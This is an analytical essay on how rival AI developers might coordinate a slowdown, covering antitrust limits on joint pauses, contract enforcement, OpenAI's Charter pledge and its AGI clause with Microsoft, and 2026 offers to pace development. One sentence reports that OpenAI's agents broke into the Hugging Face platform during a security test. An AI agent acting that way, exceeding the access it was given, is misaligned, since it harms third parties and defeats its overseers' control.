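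An auction also has an advantage over drawing lots. The US Federal Communications Commission had proposed to award mobile-phone licences by lottery, which would give each applicant an equal chance and so, in effect, an equal share. Cramton and colleagues argued that the applicants would do better to form a cartel, win the licence together and then bid for it among themselves. A lottery instead makes one of these equal claimants the sole owner, and even if that owner is free to resell, the licence may not reach whoever values it most.

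AI companies may not meet the model's conditions. Each partner needs enough cash to buy the other out, which could be impossible if the system is worth more than either company. Their valuations are also unlikely to be independent. If one company bid eagerly because its researchers had discovered that the system was far more powerful than expected, the other would want it more too and would be wary of selling. Rival developers also do not start as joint owners, so they would first have to agree to become partners, which competition law may not allow.

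### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering any justification. A joint pause could look like an agreement of this kind. A merger would avoid this rule, but American law also forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A merger between two of the three leading American developers would be an obvious target for a challenge on those grounds.

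Even if a court considered the reasons for a pause, it might not accept safety as a valid reason. An American engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on outsiders. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

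The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but the companies have little assurance that others will stop too. A signed agreement with inspections and penalties would be much more reliable, but the inspections and penalties would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had restricted output together. The companies could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.

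A successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses. In the running example, A and B save 0.2 between them by not racing. If their customers lost 0.1 as a result, the companies would owe 0.3 if they lost in court, so the agreement would be worth the risk only if the chance of losing were below 67%.

Legal suspicion of settlements between competitors is reasonable, because part of what companies lose by competing goes to their customers as lower prices and better products. If 0.15 of the 0.2 reaches customers, a settlement saves society only 0.05. If the whole 0.2 is the risk of a disaster, a settlement could benefit everyone. Competitors have an obvious reason to claim that an agreement prevents a disaster when it mostly takes gains away from customers.

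On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the alleged coordination happened largely in public, through an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his rivals' approving replies the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down alone and object only to "collective restraint". The lawsuit doesn't prove that the companies made an illegal agreement, but it gives their lawyers a reason to discourage even public statements of support for a slowdown.

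The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that they want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned their sincerity in Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

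Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already gives companies several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. However, joint testing is easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint halt. Felstead would prefer a law requiring every developer to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he considers such a law unlikely in the near term.

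### What a court could do after a breach

A contract about advanced AI also has to cover events that nobody has seen and that engineers may not be able to define. When the two sides disagree about what the contract means, a court may take years to decide.

Suppose A and B have agreed to share a prize 60–40, and A keeps everything. A gains 0.4 of the prize by breaking the contract. If B wins in court three years later and A discounts the future by 5% a year, the award must be 0.47 of the prize to cancel A's gain. If there is only a 50% chance that the court can make A pay, the award must be 0.93. If the chance is below 47%, the award must exceed the value of the whole prize. A judge could order A to stop before the trial, but only if B discovered the breach in time and could explain it to someone outside the field.

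The owner of a decisive AI system might be able to defy a court, and windfall clauses have the same problem. Courts still make a large difference for less powerful systems, because a company's offices, bank accounts and customers are within a court's reach and its directors can go to prison for contempt.

### OpenAI's pledge to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

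The Charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether another project is close to building AGI, whether its values are acceptable, and whether it is cautious enough. OpenAI would have to estimate the rival's progress without seeing its best results, which the rival would keep secret. OpenAI would have to stop competing if it put the rival's chance of success at 55% but not at 45%, and no outsider could show which estimate was right. If several developers were only months apart, all of them might pass the two-year test, and OpenAI could claim to be ahead.

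No rival gave OpenAI anything in return for the pledge, so it would be difficult to enforce as a contract. The main penalty for breaking it would be the anger of employees and the public. OpenAI also left the terms of its help to be settled when it would have the least bargaining power. If B's chance of winning had fallen from 40% to 10%, B could expect only 0.08 from continuing to race, so A could get B's help for a quarter of what B would have wanted earlier. Any agreement to stop competing would also raise the antitrust questions that now surround a pause.

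*Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the OpenAI Charter's clause on stepping aside, together with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer included a commitment to step aside, although the Charter was still on its website in June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently written that the answer to the temptations of AGI was to share the technology broadly. Whether or not OpenAI still considers itself bound, it could change its position without anyone else's consent.

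### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and their contract made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI alone could decide that it had. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as a system that could do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human, which left plenty of room for argument.

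The two companies also tried a financial test. The programmer Simon Willison recounts on his blog a December 2024 report that they had defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but this test required a forecast of whether a system could earn them. Profits also depend on prices and competitors, so a company could earn $100 billion from a widely used system well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn much less.

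In October 2025, the companies gave an independent panel of experts the job of verifying any declaration by OpenAI. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reports that both companies were to set up the panel. They also made several of Microsoft's rights less dependent on the panel's verdict, and six months later they went further. Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026) set out the terms:

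| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Sale of OpenAI's products through other cloud providers | Restricted for programming interfaces until AGI | Allowed for all products |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, whatever OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap |

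Ending the payments on a fixed date might suit both sides better. Suppose the remaining payments are worth 10. If OpenAI alone decides when they end, it gains 10 by declaring AGI too early. If it needs the approval of a panel that would wrongly accept one premature declaration in five, declaring early is still worth 2 on average. With a fixed date, OpenAI gains nothing by declaring early, and Microsoft no longer benefits from insisting that AGI is still further off. The disadvantage is that the payments end at the same time whether AGI arrives in 2027 or never.

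After its 2025 deal with OpenAI, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion. If AGI makes OpenAI far more valuable, Microsoft benefits as a shareholder without having to prove that AGI exists.

The companies may have had other reasons for the changes, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through more cloud providers. They were also partners who both gained from continuing to work together. Still, even with courts available to them, they moved the payments from a technical threshold to a date. Rivals negotiating a pause could not easily use a date, because a pause is meant to stop development at a dangerous level of capability, whenever that comes. They could use something measurable in place of that level, as the 2025 agreement did when it limited computing power for models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology before any declaration of AGI. As with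 arms control, such limits could become outdated, in this case because of better algorithms.

### Offers to slow down if others do

In 2023, an open letter asked every AI developer to pause its largest training runs for six months, and none did. By 2026, some developers were making conditional offers. Felstead quotes a June statement in which Anthropic said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted several developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules for starting and ending the pause. It thought that if one developer stopped alone, this would mostly change which developer was ahead.

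In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman also raised the possibility of pacing development that month, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test.

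The most prominent proposal came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whether or not its rivals did so. He then called for limits on the rate of progress, which would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually for an agreement with authoritarian governments. He added that "pacing" did not mean halting training. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours.

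Endorsements like these do not start a slowdown, because two companies can be sincere and still keep racing if each will slow down only after the other has. They need to agree on a date and a definition of "slow", but competition law may forbid such an agreement. Outside evaluators are easier to arrange because a company can invite them without its rivals' consent. They would also let each company learn whether the others were keeping their word. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too and need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin safety work. The former White House adviser David Sacks challenged both companies to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise their proposals would look like an attempt to capture the regulator.

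The White House chose a weaker arrangement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment but apparently no legal penalty.

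Competition from China limits what even a binding agreement among American companies could do. Amodei argues that these companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. Epoch AI measured an average lead of seven months. If American companies worked at half their usual speed while Chinese companies maintained their own, that lead would disappear in 14 months. At four-fifths of the usual speed, it would last 35 months. The lead might last longer if Chinese developers make progress partly by learning from American models, since slower American progress would give them less to learn from.

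By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. A law would solve the antitrust problem and give the companies an enforcer. On 6 December he said he would support a pause if China joined. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the freeze would have to be global and verifiable. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), Amodei put the chances of China joining at "very low" but thought the United States should try. On those terms, American companies would pause only after their government reached an agreement with China, and no court could enforce that agreement.
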